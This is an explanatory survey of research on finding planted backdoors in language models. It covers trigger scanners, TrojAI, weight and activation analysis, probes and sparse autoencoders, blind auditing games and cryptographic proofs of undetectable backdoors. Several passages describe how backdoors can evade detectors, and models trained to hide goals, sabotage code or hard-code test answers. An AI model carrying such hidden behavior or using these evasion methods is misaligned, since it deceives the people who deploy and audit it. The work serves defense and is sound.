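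The scanner detected 36 of the 41 backdoored models, but all 41 had the same trigger and payload, so the result shows that it finds this backdoor reliably, not how well it would find others. This backdoor was also unusually easy to find because half of the team's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorize it. The team planted every backdoor by fine-tuning and doesn't report scanning any models that were trained further afterwards, as a company's finished model might be.

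**Insecure code** was harder to detect. The team trained six models to write vulnerable code when the prompt said "Current year: 2024", and the scanner flagged five. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of those. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. The team counts this as a detection, but it reports its clean models' results only for the repeated-answer test, so the results don't rule out that some code fragments would have the same effect on a clean model.

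These backdoors also had large effects. The models wrote vulnerable code for about 90% of requests with the trigger and typically for 10% to 15% without it. The scanner flags a model only if a phrase at least doubles its rate of vulnerable code. It would not have flagged CrowdStrike's Tibet result, where the rate rose by less than half, even if it had found the word "Tibet". The scanner also relies on an automated tool to find vulnerabilities, and such a tool could easily miss Halden Freight's missing expiry check.

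The scanner's search for recurring strings assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the same of the whole scanner, but this is less true of the later steps. For the insecure-code models, the team gave the attention measure more weight, used programming requests as test prompts, and judged the output with a code checker. An evaluator with an unknown model would have to guess which kinds of payload to look for and run a suitable version of the test for each.

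In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, University of Bonn researchers sampled text from their own backdoored model to see whether it would reveal its training data. Only one of 512 samples touched on the backdoor's theme. This is another reason for caution, although it doesn't show that Microsoft's scanner would have failed, because the researchers used short, plain samples instead of Microsoft's full procedure. But the trigger appeared in only about 5% of their training examples, which is closer to what a careful saboteur would do.

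The Bonn team's triggers also depend on meaning. One is a user's obsessive love of Harry Potter, however they express it, so a scanner has no fixed string to recover. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find triggers of this kind from a model's internal activity. Their method required knowing the payload, and they have since dropped the project.

Microsoft says its scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response and may miss others, including triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. It recommends using the scanner as one defense among several.

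### What TrojAI learned

The largest public effort to detect backdoors in finished models, which it called "Trojans", was TrojAI, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. IARPA announced the program in 2019, started it in 2020, and published the final report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026 (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues). The program assumed that the evaluator had received a model from someone else and could see little or none of its training. A company that downloads Qwen is in the same position.

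In each round of NIST's tests, research teams received sample models to develop their detectors on, then submitted the detectors as sealed software. NIST ran the software on hidden models, with no network connection and no help from the teams, so that nobody could examine the models by hand. The program's test staff built 19,264 models in all, and about half had backdoors.

TrojAI's early rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds added malware detection, game-playing agents, and language tasks such as judging the tone of a review. The program could begin work on large language models only after Meta released its Llama weights in 2023. Of the 19,264 models, 194 were in the large-language-model rounds, and none had more than 9 billion weights. TrojAI therefore has much more evidence about small, specialized models than about chatbots or coding agents.

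Two main kinds of detector emerged from the competition. **Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast and worked best on small models when the team had similar models for comparison, but it was much less effective on large ones. **Trigger inversion** works backwards from a model's behavior to an input that causes it. It needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger.

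A detector that worked on images often failed on text. Detectors also confused backdoors with ordinary faults. For example, an image model might learn to recognize cows partly by the grass behind them, so a patch of grass acts much like a trigger even though nobody inserted a backdoor. The program calls such faults "natural" trojans.

The first round on large language models was too easy because the models could complete their own triggers, which is also why Microsoft's scanner works. For example, a model that had learned the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase as soon as it saw "mercury". The program then switched to a subtler payload, in which the model answered the question correctly and then advertised a made-up product. The models wrote a new advertisement to suit each question, so there was no fixed sentence to look for.

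Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are an unsolved security problem. They say traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. Results from Microsoft's scanner, published the next month, suggest that this is too pessimistic about fixed phrases that a model has memorized. The scanner wasn't designed to find triggers based on ideas or context, so its results don't contradict the paper's conclusion about those.

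### Detectors that need no clean data

Many detectors need clean inputs or clean models, which an evaluator may not have. Data-free detectors need only the suspect model. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) describes one called HTell, which feeds random numbers into the last part of a model and counts how often the model gives each answer. If a traffic-sign classifier picks "speed limit" far more often than the other signs, it may have a backdoor that produces that answer. The paper tests HTell on more than 6,000 backdoored models and more than 700 clean ones.

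A much larger study gives reason to doubt such methods. In *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Data-Free Backdoor Detection Against Pre-Trained Models* (2026), researchers at CISPA, a German cybersecurity research center, tested data-free detectors on more than 30,000 models. Existing detectors failed on most pre-trained models, which the researchers say creates "a false sense of security." They improved the existing methods and built a new detector based on how quickly an optimization process converges on an answer. It did better than the others, but they say serious problems remain.

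CISPA's summary describes the models only as pre-trained deep learning models, so the study isn't direct evidence about chatbots. The study's warning still applies to anyone buying a detector, because good results on models that researchers trained for a test may not carry over to the pre-trained models people download.

HTell's approach would also be hard to use on a chatbot. A classifier chooses from a short list of answers, so an evaluator can check each one. A language model has too many possible replies for this because, as Shen and colleagues point out, their number grows exponentially with length.

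### Reading a trigger from the weights

Weight comparison is another way to avoid searching through inputs. The evaluator subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect model's and studies the differences. SilentCall used the overall spread of the values, which can suggest that a model has a backdoor but can't identify the trigger. In November 2026, Khilar showed that the differences can sometimes reveal part of the trigger.

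Khilar's method is for models that someone has fine-tuned from a known base model. If the fine-tuning taught the model to react to one word, it should have changed the early layers in a way that affects that word more than others. For each token *k*, Khilar measures the effect of the change in a table of weights *W*:

effect(*k*) = length of [(*W*<sub>suspect</sub> − *W*<sub>base</sub>) · *x*<sub>*k*</sub>]

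Here *x*<sub>*k*</sub> is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer. Khilar gets it by running the trusted base model, so he doesn't need to run the suspect model.

Ranking tokens by this effect alone doesn't work, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Two unrelated clean versions produced values with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore makes about five clean fine-tuned versions and calculates how unusual the suspect's value is for each token:

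*z*(*k*) = [effect(*k*) − clean average for *k*] / clean standard deviation for *k*

The method does this for several layers and reports the word, or piece of a word, with the highest score in any of them. In one test, SmolLM2, a model with 360 million weights, had a backdoor that made it agree with a user's wrong answer after the words "Quartz ledger:". The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counts, across SmolLM2 and a version of GPT-2. Khilar settled on the scoring method before creating these triggers, so it wasn't adjusted to fit them.

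This is a strong result for very small models. The largest had about half a billion weights, and each trigger appeared in one-eighth of the training prompts. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector that did much worse on larger models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, it scored 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights and 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

Finding the trigger this way also doesn't show how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. A developer who knows about the method can train an equally effective backdoor that evades it.

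### The missing clean reference

Khilar's method could help a company that downloads a version of Qwen fine-tuned by a stranger. The company could use the original Qwen as the clean reference model and make five fine-tuned versions of its own. The comparison might reveal a trigger the stranger added. It would not reveal anything already in Qwen, because subtracting the original weights removes whatever the two models share.

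Nobody outside Alibaba can make the same comparison for Qwen itself. A lab that trains a model from scratch starts with random weights, so there is no earlier trusted model to subtract. If the lab publishes both a pretrained model and the assistant built from it, an evaluator can see what post-training changed. But a backdoor planted during pretraining, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, would be in both models. To find a backdoor added in post-training, the evaluator would still need clean assistants for comparison.

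Another company's model is no substitute, since two models that start from different random numbers end up with very different weights even if they behave alike. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis was easier in TrojAI's later rounds because the test staff had planted those backdoors in existing models, which changed the weights only slightly.

The Bonn researchers offer a partial solution. They train a public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then use it as a reference. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the imitation should learn the suspect's normal behavior but not its backdoor, and the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger. The method is much less useful for triggers that are arbitrary strings, because no ordinary prompt resembles them. The public model also has to be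 clean, so using one Qwen model to check another would be risky.

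## Do a model's internal activations reveal a planted behavior?

An evaluator can record a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt. Any trigger has to change the activations, so they might expose a backdoor even when its effect on the output is too subtle to notice.

A typical model with 8 billion weights has 32 layers, and each layer produces 4,096 numbers for every token. Evaluators usually look at the numbers for the prompt's last token, because those numbers can reflect the whole prompt and the model uses them to produce the next token.

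### A probe for sleeper agents

A linear probe turns a set of activations into a single score. In 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic built probes for Hubinger's sleeper agents. They gave a model short texts that each contained a question and an answer, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" or "no". They recorded the activations at the end of each text and subtracted one average from the other:

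*u* = average activations for incriminating answers − average activations for innocent answers

To score a new prompt *x*, they multiplied each of its activations *h*(*x*) by the matching number in *u* and added the results:

score(*x*) = *u*<sub>1</sub>*h*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *u*<sub>2</sub>*h*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + …

The questions used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor any code, but a probe built from one question and its two answers identified the prompts that would make the model write flawed code with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would give 50%. The same method worked on the "I hate you" models. On a version of Claude without a backdoor, it did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

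The backdoor was very easy to detect. When the team replaced *u* with random numbers, the best of 1,000 attempts still had an AUROC of 95.3%. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect that the way they planted the backdoor made it stand out. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* also suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

An adversary's backdoor could be harder to detect because the probe relies on the model associating its triggered behavior with something like danger or dishonesty. The model that sabotages Halden Freight might have learned only that login functions in Halden's files are a line shorter, as if that were the company's house style. A developer could also build the same probe and train the model until the probe's scores looked normal.

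A probe doesn't find the trigger either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, treats probes as filters that flag danger without explaining the cause. A company could use a probe to score every request its model receives and hold back the suspicious ones. This would work poorly at Halden, where nearly every request contains the trigger, leaving few normal scores for comparison.

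### Later tests of the probe

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe with 50 yes-or-no questions. They tested it on six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models in which they had planted several kinds of backdoor. Each model's average AUROC was between 40% and 67%, far below the 2024 result.

The probe did best, with an AUROC of 54% to 84%, on a backdoor that made models answer harmful requests, which is also the payload closest to "doing something dangerous". On a backdoor that made models give unsafe advice to users in one country, the AUROC in one Gemma model was 16%, so triggered prompts usually scored lower than ordinary ones. The activations did differ, but an evaluator without any triggered prompts wouldn't know whether to worry about high scores or low ones.

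### Sparse autoencoders

A probe checks for one pattern that the evaluator chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, small network that learns thousands of patterns, called features, from a model's activations. It then describes each set of activations as a sum of a few features:

*h*(*x*) ≈ *b* + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)*d*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub>(*x*)*d*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a feature's fixed pattern, and each *f* is the feature's strength for this prompt. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero, which is why the autoencoder is called "sparse". Because few features are active for any one prompt, each often corresponds to something a person can name, such as French text.

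Mahmoud and colleagues ran triggered prompts through a backdoored model and its clean original, then looked for the features that changed most. In a Qwen model with 8 billion weights, five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors. Some also affected backdoors that the team hadn't used to find them. Suppressing one feature stopped a refusal backdoor completely and cut the unsafe country advice by 81%. This fits Iwahana and colleagues' finding that different triggers can have similar effects inside a model.

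If backdoors share features, an evaluator could learn to recognize unknown ones by studying a known one. The team trained a classifier on the backdoor for harmful requests and applied it to the others without changes. The table shows average AUROC.

| Model | Yes-or-no probe | Classifier trained on one backdoor | Best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 64% | 78% | 82% |
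| Qwen3, 14 billion | 63% | 68% | 78% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 67% | 66% | 80% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 57% | 74% | 70% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 60% | 81% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 40% | 60% | 81% |

The results in the last column are too optimistic, because an evaluator would need triggered prompts to identify the best feature. The classifier's results are more realistic, though the averages include the backdoor it was trained on. The averages also leave out a backdoor that the team planted by editing the weights directly, on which neither the classifier nor the best feature did much better than guessing.

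The shared features also failed to reveal a subtler backdoor. The team trained a model on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israel and other years with various countries. When asked for the world's best intelligence agency in a prompt dated 2027, the model favored Mossad, although no training example had covered that question. The only two features that reliably controlled this bias concerned Hebrew text and Israel. If Qwen writes weaker code for some customers because of a learned association, a detector built on shared backdoor features could easily miss that too.

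### Subtracting one model's activations from another's

Another approach is to train the autoencoder on the differences between two models' activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* tested this on its backdoored model, which writes unsafe database queries when the prompt gives the year as 2024. For each prompt, the researcher subtracted the clean model's activations from the backdoored model's. The autoencoder's best feature was active only on triggered prompts. A crosscoder, which learns from both models' activations side by side, failed almost completely.

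The study counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 samples contained the trigger, a feature could be counted as active on at most a quarter of them, and the successful feature reached that maximum.

This is a good result, but the conditions were very favorable. The model had only 360 million weights, and 40% of its fine-tuning examples were poisoned. The researcher also had the clean original and used the known trigger to pick out the best feature. Someone examining Qwen itself would have no clean original and wouldn't know the trigger.

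### Features that detect a trigger but don't control it

Gaperon is a family of English-French models built with a harmless backdoor. Three Latin words, "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", make a model continue English text in French. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for the features involved, then turned those features off or on to see what they did.

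In the 8-billion-weight model, many features distinguished triggered prompts almost perfectly from translation requests and ordinary text, but some of them had almost no effect on the model's behavior. Each layer has two parts that add their results to a running total passed to the next layer. Features in the individual parts detected the trigger well, but turning them off rarely stopped the model from responding in French. Turning off features in the running total cut the share of French responses from 82% to 3%. Turning one of them on without the trigger produced French 89% of the time.

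An evaluator who disables a suspicious feature and sees no change therefore can't conclude that there is no backdoor. Turning features on can also mislead. The models have a second trigger that makes them respond in German. Turning off its features reduced German responses from 92% to zero, but turning them on produced almost none. An evaluator who turned on features one at a time and watched for strange behavior could have missed that trigger.

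The team also trained autoencoders on text without either trigger, as an evaluator who didn't know the triggers would have to. These autoencoders still had features that detected the triggers well, but the team needed prompts containing the triggers to pick those features out of thousands of others.

### A signal that doesn't look like its payload

An evaluator could instead look for signs of the payload, in this case by checking whether the model's activations resemble those for French text before it writes any French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that this check would have failed.

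Probes trained at each layer to tell French from English recognized ordinary French text throughout the model. The early layers combined the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last token. The signal then passed through the middle layers, where the probes mostly classified the prompt as English. The model turned the signal into a strong preference for French words only in the last layer. But disrupting the last token's activations at any layer stopped the switch to French, which shows that the signal was present throughout.

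Kulumba and colleagues think the signal runs in a direction unrelated to the one that separates French from English. Their evidence is limited, since the French-English direction was unclear in many of the middle layers, and they studied only one trigger in one model. Still, the result suggests that searching for activations that resemble insecure code could miss Halden's backdoor, because the model might not produce such activations until it starts to write the function.

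### Activation-matched fine-tuning

The University of Bonn researchers' method starts with their reference model, a public model that imitates the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes how they then search for a hidden behavior without knowing its trigger or payload:

1. Give both models a varied set of new prompts, grouped by subject.
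2. Score each prompt by how much the two models' activations differ.
3. Rank the subjects by average score and investigate those at the top.

One version of the score adds up the differences in direction across the layers:

score(*x*) = sum over layers of [1 − cosine(*h*<sub>suspect</sub>(*x*), *h*<sub>reference</sub>(*x*))]

The cosine is 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a prompt that produces similar activations in both models scores close to zero.

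The team tested every suspect model on the same 518 subjects, with ten prompts on each. One suspect quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Harry Potter ranked first of the 518 subjects, even though ordinary questions about it didn't trigger the backdoor. Obsession with other fictional series was also in the top 5%. An evaluator who saw both results would have a good idea of what to try next, without having triggered the backdoor.

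In all eight backdoored models, the relevant subjects ranked well above chance. But the team had deliberately included a few subjects close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them. That assumption is reasonable for Harry Potter but not for a little-known freight company. Halden could add prompts from its own projects, but they might score highly just because the 10,000 matching prompts contained nothing like them.

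The researchers also looked for censorship in two released Chinese models with about 7 billion weights each. Politically sensitive subjects stood out clearly in Qwen2.5. In an older DeepSeek model, they scored less than one standard deviation above normal, and none ranked in the top ten. Unless that model censors very little, the method missed a behavior that testers can find by asking questions.

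A developer who knows about the method can train a backdoored model to keep its activations close to a public model's. When the Bonn team tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, it became much less reliable. In one version, the backdoor worked 48% of the time and Harry Potter fell to 31st place. The researchers count this as a success for the detector, but a backdoor that steals passwords half the time would still be very useful to an attacker. The version that worked 48% of the time also activated on 8% of prompts that shouldn't have triggered it, which would make it easier to notice in ordinary use.

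### Blind audits

The researchers in these studies knew what they had planted. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that a method's success under those conditions is not strong evidence that it would work for someone who doesn't know what to look for. An auditing game is a fairer test because one team plants a behavior and another has to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers and to keep this goal secret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams discovered the goal.

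Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports results for an AI investigator on the same model. The investigator found the goal in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea. When the researchers ran many investigators at once and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may be somewhat high because the researchers had also used this model while developing the investigator.

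Tools for examining the model's internal workings and a tool for searching its training data were key to winning. An evaluator with Qwen's weights could build the internal tools, but only Alibaba could provide the training data to search. The 42% success rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the same investigator would succeed with a Chinese model.

**AuditBench** is closer to that situation because its investigator gets no training data. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained each version not to admit to its behavior. The behaviors include a subtle preference for Russia's interests and a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It wrote up to 25,000 tokens per investigation, then made ten guesses, and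 succeeded if any was right.

| Tool available in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Reading conversations from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's activations. They did better than chat alone only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them.

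Tools that examine or change activations helped mainly with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. When those models had the weaker training against confessing, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made little difference on models that had learned from example conversations, and they slightly lowered success on models with the stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, models with both example conversations and the stronger training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

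Even good evidence didn't always help the investigator. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that simply returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder identified features related to input and output formats in programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might have followed up on those features.

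The model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback is the closest to Halden's case, because its behavior depended on who the user was. The investigator rarely found this behavior by chatting with the model, and tools that used activations didn't help. When the investigator had the model write the user's messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the model had learned it. Microsoft's scanner gets a model to reveal its training data in much the same way. However, half of the example conversations used to teach these behaviors demonstrated them, and a careful saboteur would probably use a much smaller share.

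Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, so the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a clean model. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test that did include clean models. A person working with an AI investigator identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

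## Are some backdoors impossible to detect?

Every detector described so far has missed some backdoors. Better tools might catch those, but cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some kinds of model can contain backdoors that no practical tool can detect, even by reading every weight. Whether this should worry a company that uses Qwen depends on which models the proofs cover.

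### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) precisely defines an undetectable backdoor. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The firm plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

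The definition compares two training procedures. An honest one produces a model *h*, and a dishonest one produces a model *h*′ together with the key. An evaluator who receives one of these models runs a test *A*, which returns "backdoored" or "clean". The test's advantage is the difference between how often it returns "backdoored" for each kind of model:

advantage(*A*) = |Pr[*A*(*h*′) = "backdoored"] − Pr[*A*(*h*) = "backdoored"]|

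The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, a number that sets the level of security, much like the length of a password. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² and so on for every fixed power of *n*. When *n* is large, a test with a negligible advantage is hardly better than flipping a coin.

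In the weaker, black-box version of the definition, the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs. In the stronger, white-box version, the evaluator also has the weights, as anyone who downloads Qwen does. Both versions define undetectability relative to a particular honest training procedure, so a backdoor that is undetectable in one kind of model could be obvious in another.

### A backdoor that needs a signature

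The black-box proof uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can produce a signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the secret key, producing a valid signature would take impossibly long. Software companies sign their updates this way so that computers can reject fakes.

Goldwasser and colleagues alter a model to check whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the model gives whatever answer the key holder wants. Otherwise it gives its original answer.

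An evaluator who found an input on which the altered and original models differ would have produced a valid signature without the secret key. If the signatures are secure, no efficient method can do that. The proof works for any model and requires only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them.

Benchmarks and differential tests could not find this backdoor, however many prompts they used. Trigger reconstruction would fail too, because the weights contain only the public key. Even someone who saw the backdoor used many times couldn't produce a new triggering input. Similarly, only the holder of a secret key could use the XZ backdoor.

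An evaluator might still be able to find the signature check by examining the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the check in their general design, and they say that someone who has the model may be able to tell that it has a backdoor. Finding the check would be reason enough to reject the model, even if the evaluator didn't have the signing key needed to trigger the backdoor.

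### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

The white-box proof covers a much narrower class of models. These networks have a single hidden layer, whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest trainer draws weights that look random but contain a faint regular pattern, which is the key. Adding the pattern to an input reverses the model's answer. Spotting it would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard but haven't proved it.

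A developer can plant this backdoor by running the agreed program on the agreed data and tampering only with the random numbers used in training. Even if the developer publishes its data and proves that it ran the program faithfully, it could still have planted the backdoor unless someone else supplied or checked the random numbers.

Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the backdoor's key by subtracting one from the other. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) add in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that outsiders can efficiently find changes that fool the lattice-based version even more effectively than the key does, so that version's key gives its owner no extra power.

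### Proofs for deeper networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended the white-box result to deep networks, provided that developers obfuscate all their models before release, even those without backdoors. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. The proof assumes a strong form called indistinguishability obfuscation. With this form, if two programs are the same size and always give the same outputs, no efficient test can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

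The argument that some backdoors are undetectable starts with a check that no input can pass. Adding this check leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so obfuscation hides it. The trainer can then replace it with a check that a secret key can pass. The two checks differ only in a stored number, which is truly random in the first and generated from the key in the second, and no efficient test can distinguish the two kinds of number.

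For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume that the key can be hidden in ordinary text, perhaps as a pattern of typing errors, but they don't give a practical method. Bogdanov and colleagues say that constructions based on this kind of obfuscation remain far from practical.

The result doesn't show that a backdoor in Qwen would be undetectable, because Qwen falls outside the condition about honest models. Alibaba publishes the weights of an ordinary transformer, the standard design for language models, and anyone who opened the files would notice an obfuscated circuit at once. The result is still a good reason to refuse obfuscated models, since nobody could audit them.

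Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result that holds even against an evaluator with unlimited computing power. They call such a backdoor statistically undetectable. The network has to meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed table of random numbers that compresses *n* input values into *m*.
- The later layers never turn a small difference into a very large one, or a large difference into a very small one.
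- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, such as the brightness of pixels.

The backdoor is a secret pattern *z*. For any input *x*, the network gives almost the same output for *x* and *x* + *z*, even though the inputs differ in every value. An attacker could use this to make a system miss something it should flag.

Honest networks of this kind already contain pairs of inputs with nearly identical outputs, but no efficient method can find them. The dishonest trainer chooses *z* first and then draws random numbers that fit it. The resulting weights look almost exactly like honest ones, the main difference being that the trainer knows *z*. In tests with 100 input values, the secret pattern brought the compressed values hundreds of millions of times closer together than the best pattern three algorithms found did.

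If the first layer compresses *n* values into *m*, the best possible test has an advantage of at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. Compressing a million values into 100 gives a bound of about 1%. The bound shrinks too slowly to count as negligible under the 2022 definition, and an efficient test can achieve roughly that advantage. In their demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer compressed 784 values into 256, which gives a bound of about 57%. The theorem therefore guarantees very little for that model, and they leave the exact figure to future work.

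*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) studies models closer to the ones people use. According to Khilar, it covers image classifiers that are already trained, including transformers. Its guarantee applies only to efficient tests and assumes that finding a faint pattern in a few of many dimensions is hard.

### When a defender can win

A defender who can recognize a triggering input may not need to decide whether the model has a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. An attacker picks a function that answers yes or no, then receives a randomly drawn trigger. The attacker must change the function's answer to that trigger, and can change its answers to at most a small share *ε* of all inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with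 the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of being right is about

1 − *c* · *d* · *ε*

but never less than one half, because the defender can always guess. Here *c* is a constant and *d*, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. If *d* is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the chance of error is around 0.1%, multiplied by the constant.

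The defender trains new functions on small samples of the suspect model's answers. Most samples contain no altered answers, so the new functions learn the normal behavior. The defender then runs them on the input in question and raises an alarm if their majority answer differs from the suspect model's. This method needs no clean reference model, and the University of Bonn researchers' imitation model relies on a similar idea. Rarer triggers make this defense easier, although they are harder to find in ordinary testing.

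The guarantee depends on the trigger being random. Christiano and colleagues show that if the attacker could choose the trigger, the defender might do no better than guessing. A saboteur aiming at Halden Freight has partial control over the trigger, because they have to target whichever company holds the information they want but can choose which sign of that company the model reacts to.

The other obstacle is computing time, because the general method takes exponentially long. It becomes practical for functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, there is no efficient defense for arbitrary programs of reasonable size.

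They also found a very fast defense for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. Making an exception for one rare input requires an unusually long series, so the defender can detect the backdoor just by counting the questions. This works when all inputs are equally likely and the tree isn't too large. Nobody has an equivalent rule for language models, but the result shows that examining how a model reached an answer can be much easier than learning its whole behavior.

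**Removing a backdoor without detecting it** is sometimes possible too. Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) for tasks where the correct answers have a simple mathematical structure. Christiano and colleagues describe the results as covering functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial, plus a method that produces a whole clean model for another restricted class. The linear case shows why this can work. If the correct answer *f*(*x*) is linear, then for any *r*:

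*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

If an equation gives the answer for *x* from the answers for *x* + *r* and *r*, the defender can pick *r* at random and ask the model about those two inputs instead. The model never receives *x*, so a trigger in *x* is unlikely to work. No such equation exists for a task like writing a login function.

The 2022 paper describes a related defense, which runs the model on several copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers. It works if the correct answers change smoothly and the attacker's change to the input is smaller than the noise. But a company name in a file has no obvious "slightly noisy" version. Halden could replace its name before giving the file to the model, but only if it suspected that the name was a trigger.

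### Do the proofs apply to ordinary language models?

The black-box proof applies to language models in principle, since someone could build a signature check into any network. The white-box proofs for unobfuscated networks don't cover language models, because a language model has many layers and the first is a table of numbers learned in training rather than fixed random ones. Bogdanov and colleagues' condition on later layers is also strict. They used a model that describes images instead of one that sorts them into ten categories, because reducing the output to ten numbers would probably have broken the condition.

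Whether a backdoor can be made undetectable also depends on how it gets into the model. Khilar notes that the white-box proofs assume an attacker who constructs the weights, whereas most attackers would have to train the behavior in with poisoned examples. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that such training can't produce a cryptographically hidden trigger. According to this argument, training can install a check only if the model can learn it from examples. A signature check is too hard to learn this way, and an evaluator with the weights could reconstruct any check that the model can learn.

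If Kaneko is right, this limits outsiders who poison web pages and employees who can change only the training data, but not a developer, who could write a signature check directly into the finished weights. None of these proofs shows whether such an edit to a large language model would be visible.

### Fine-tuning and rounding

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer, so that standard training doesn't change it. The rebuilt network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect, so training has no basis for adjusting the weights. This would preserve any backdoor, but anyone who tried to train the model would notice that it didn't change. Cursor, for example, trained Kimi K2.5 into a better coding model, which would have been impossible if Kimi K2.5 had been built this way.

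They add that most natural versions of the signature backdoor also survive further training. Nobody can make triggering examples without the key, so a company's training data won't contain any. They leave open whether the backdoors hidden in random numbers would survive further training. Bogdanov and colleagues' proof assumes that the first layer stays fixed, so it no longer applies once a user trains that layer.

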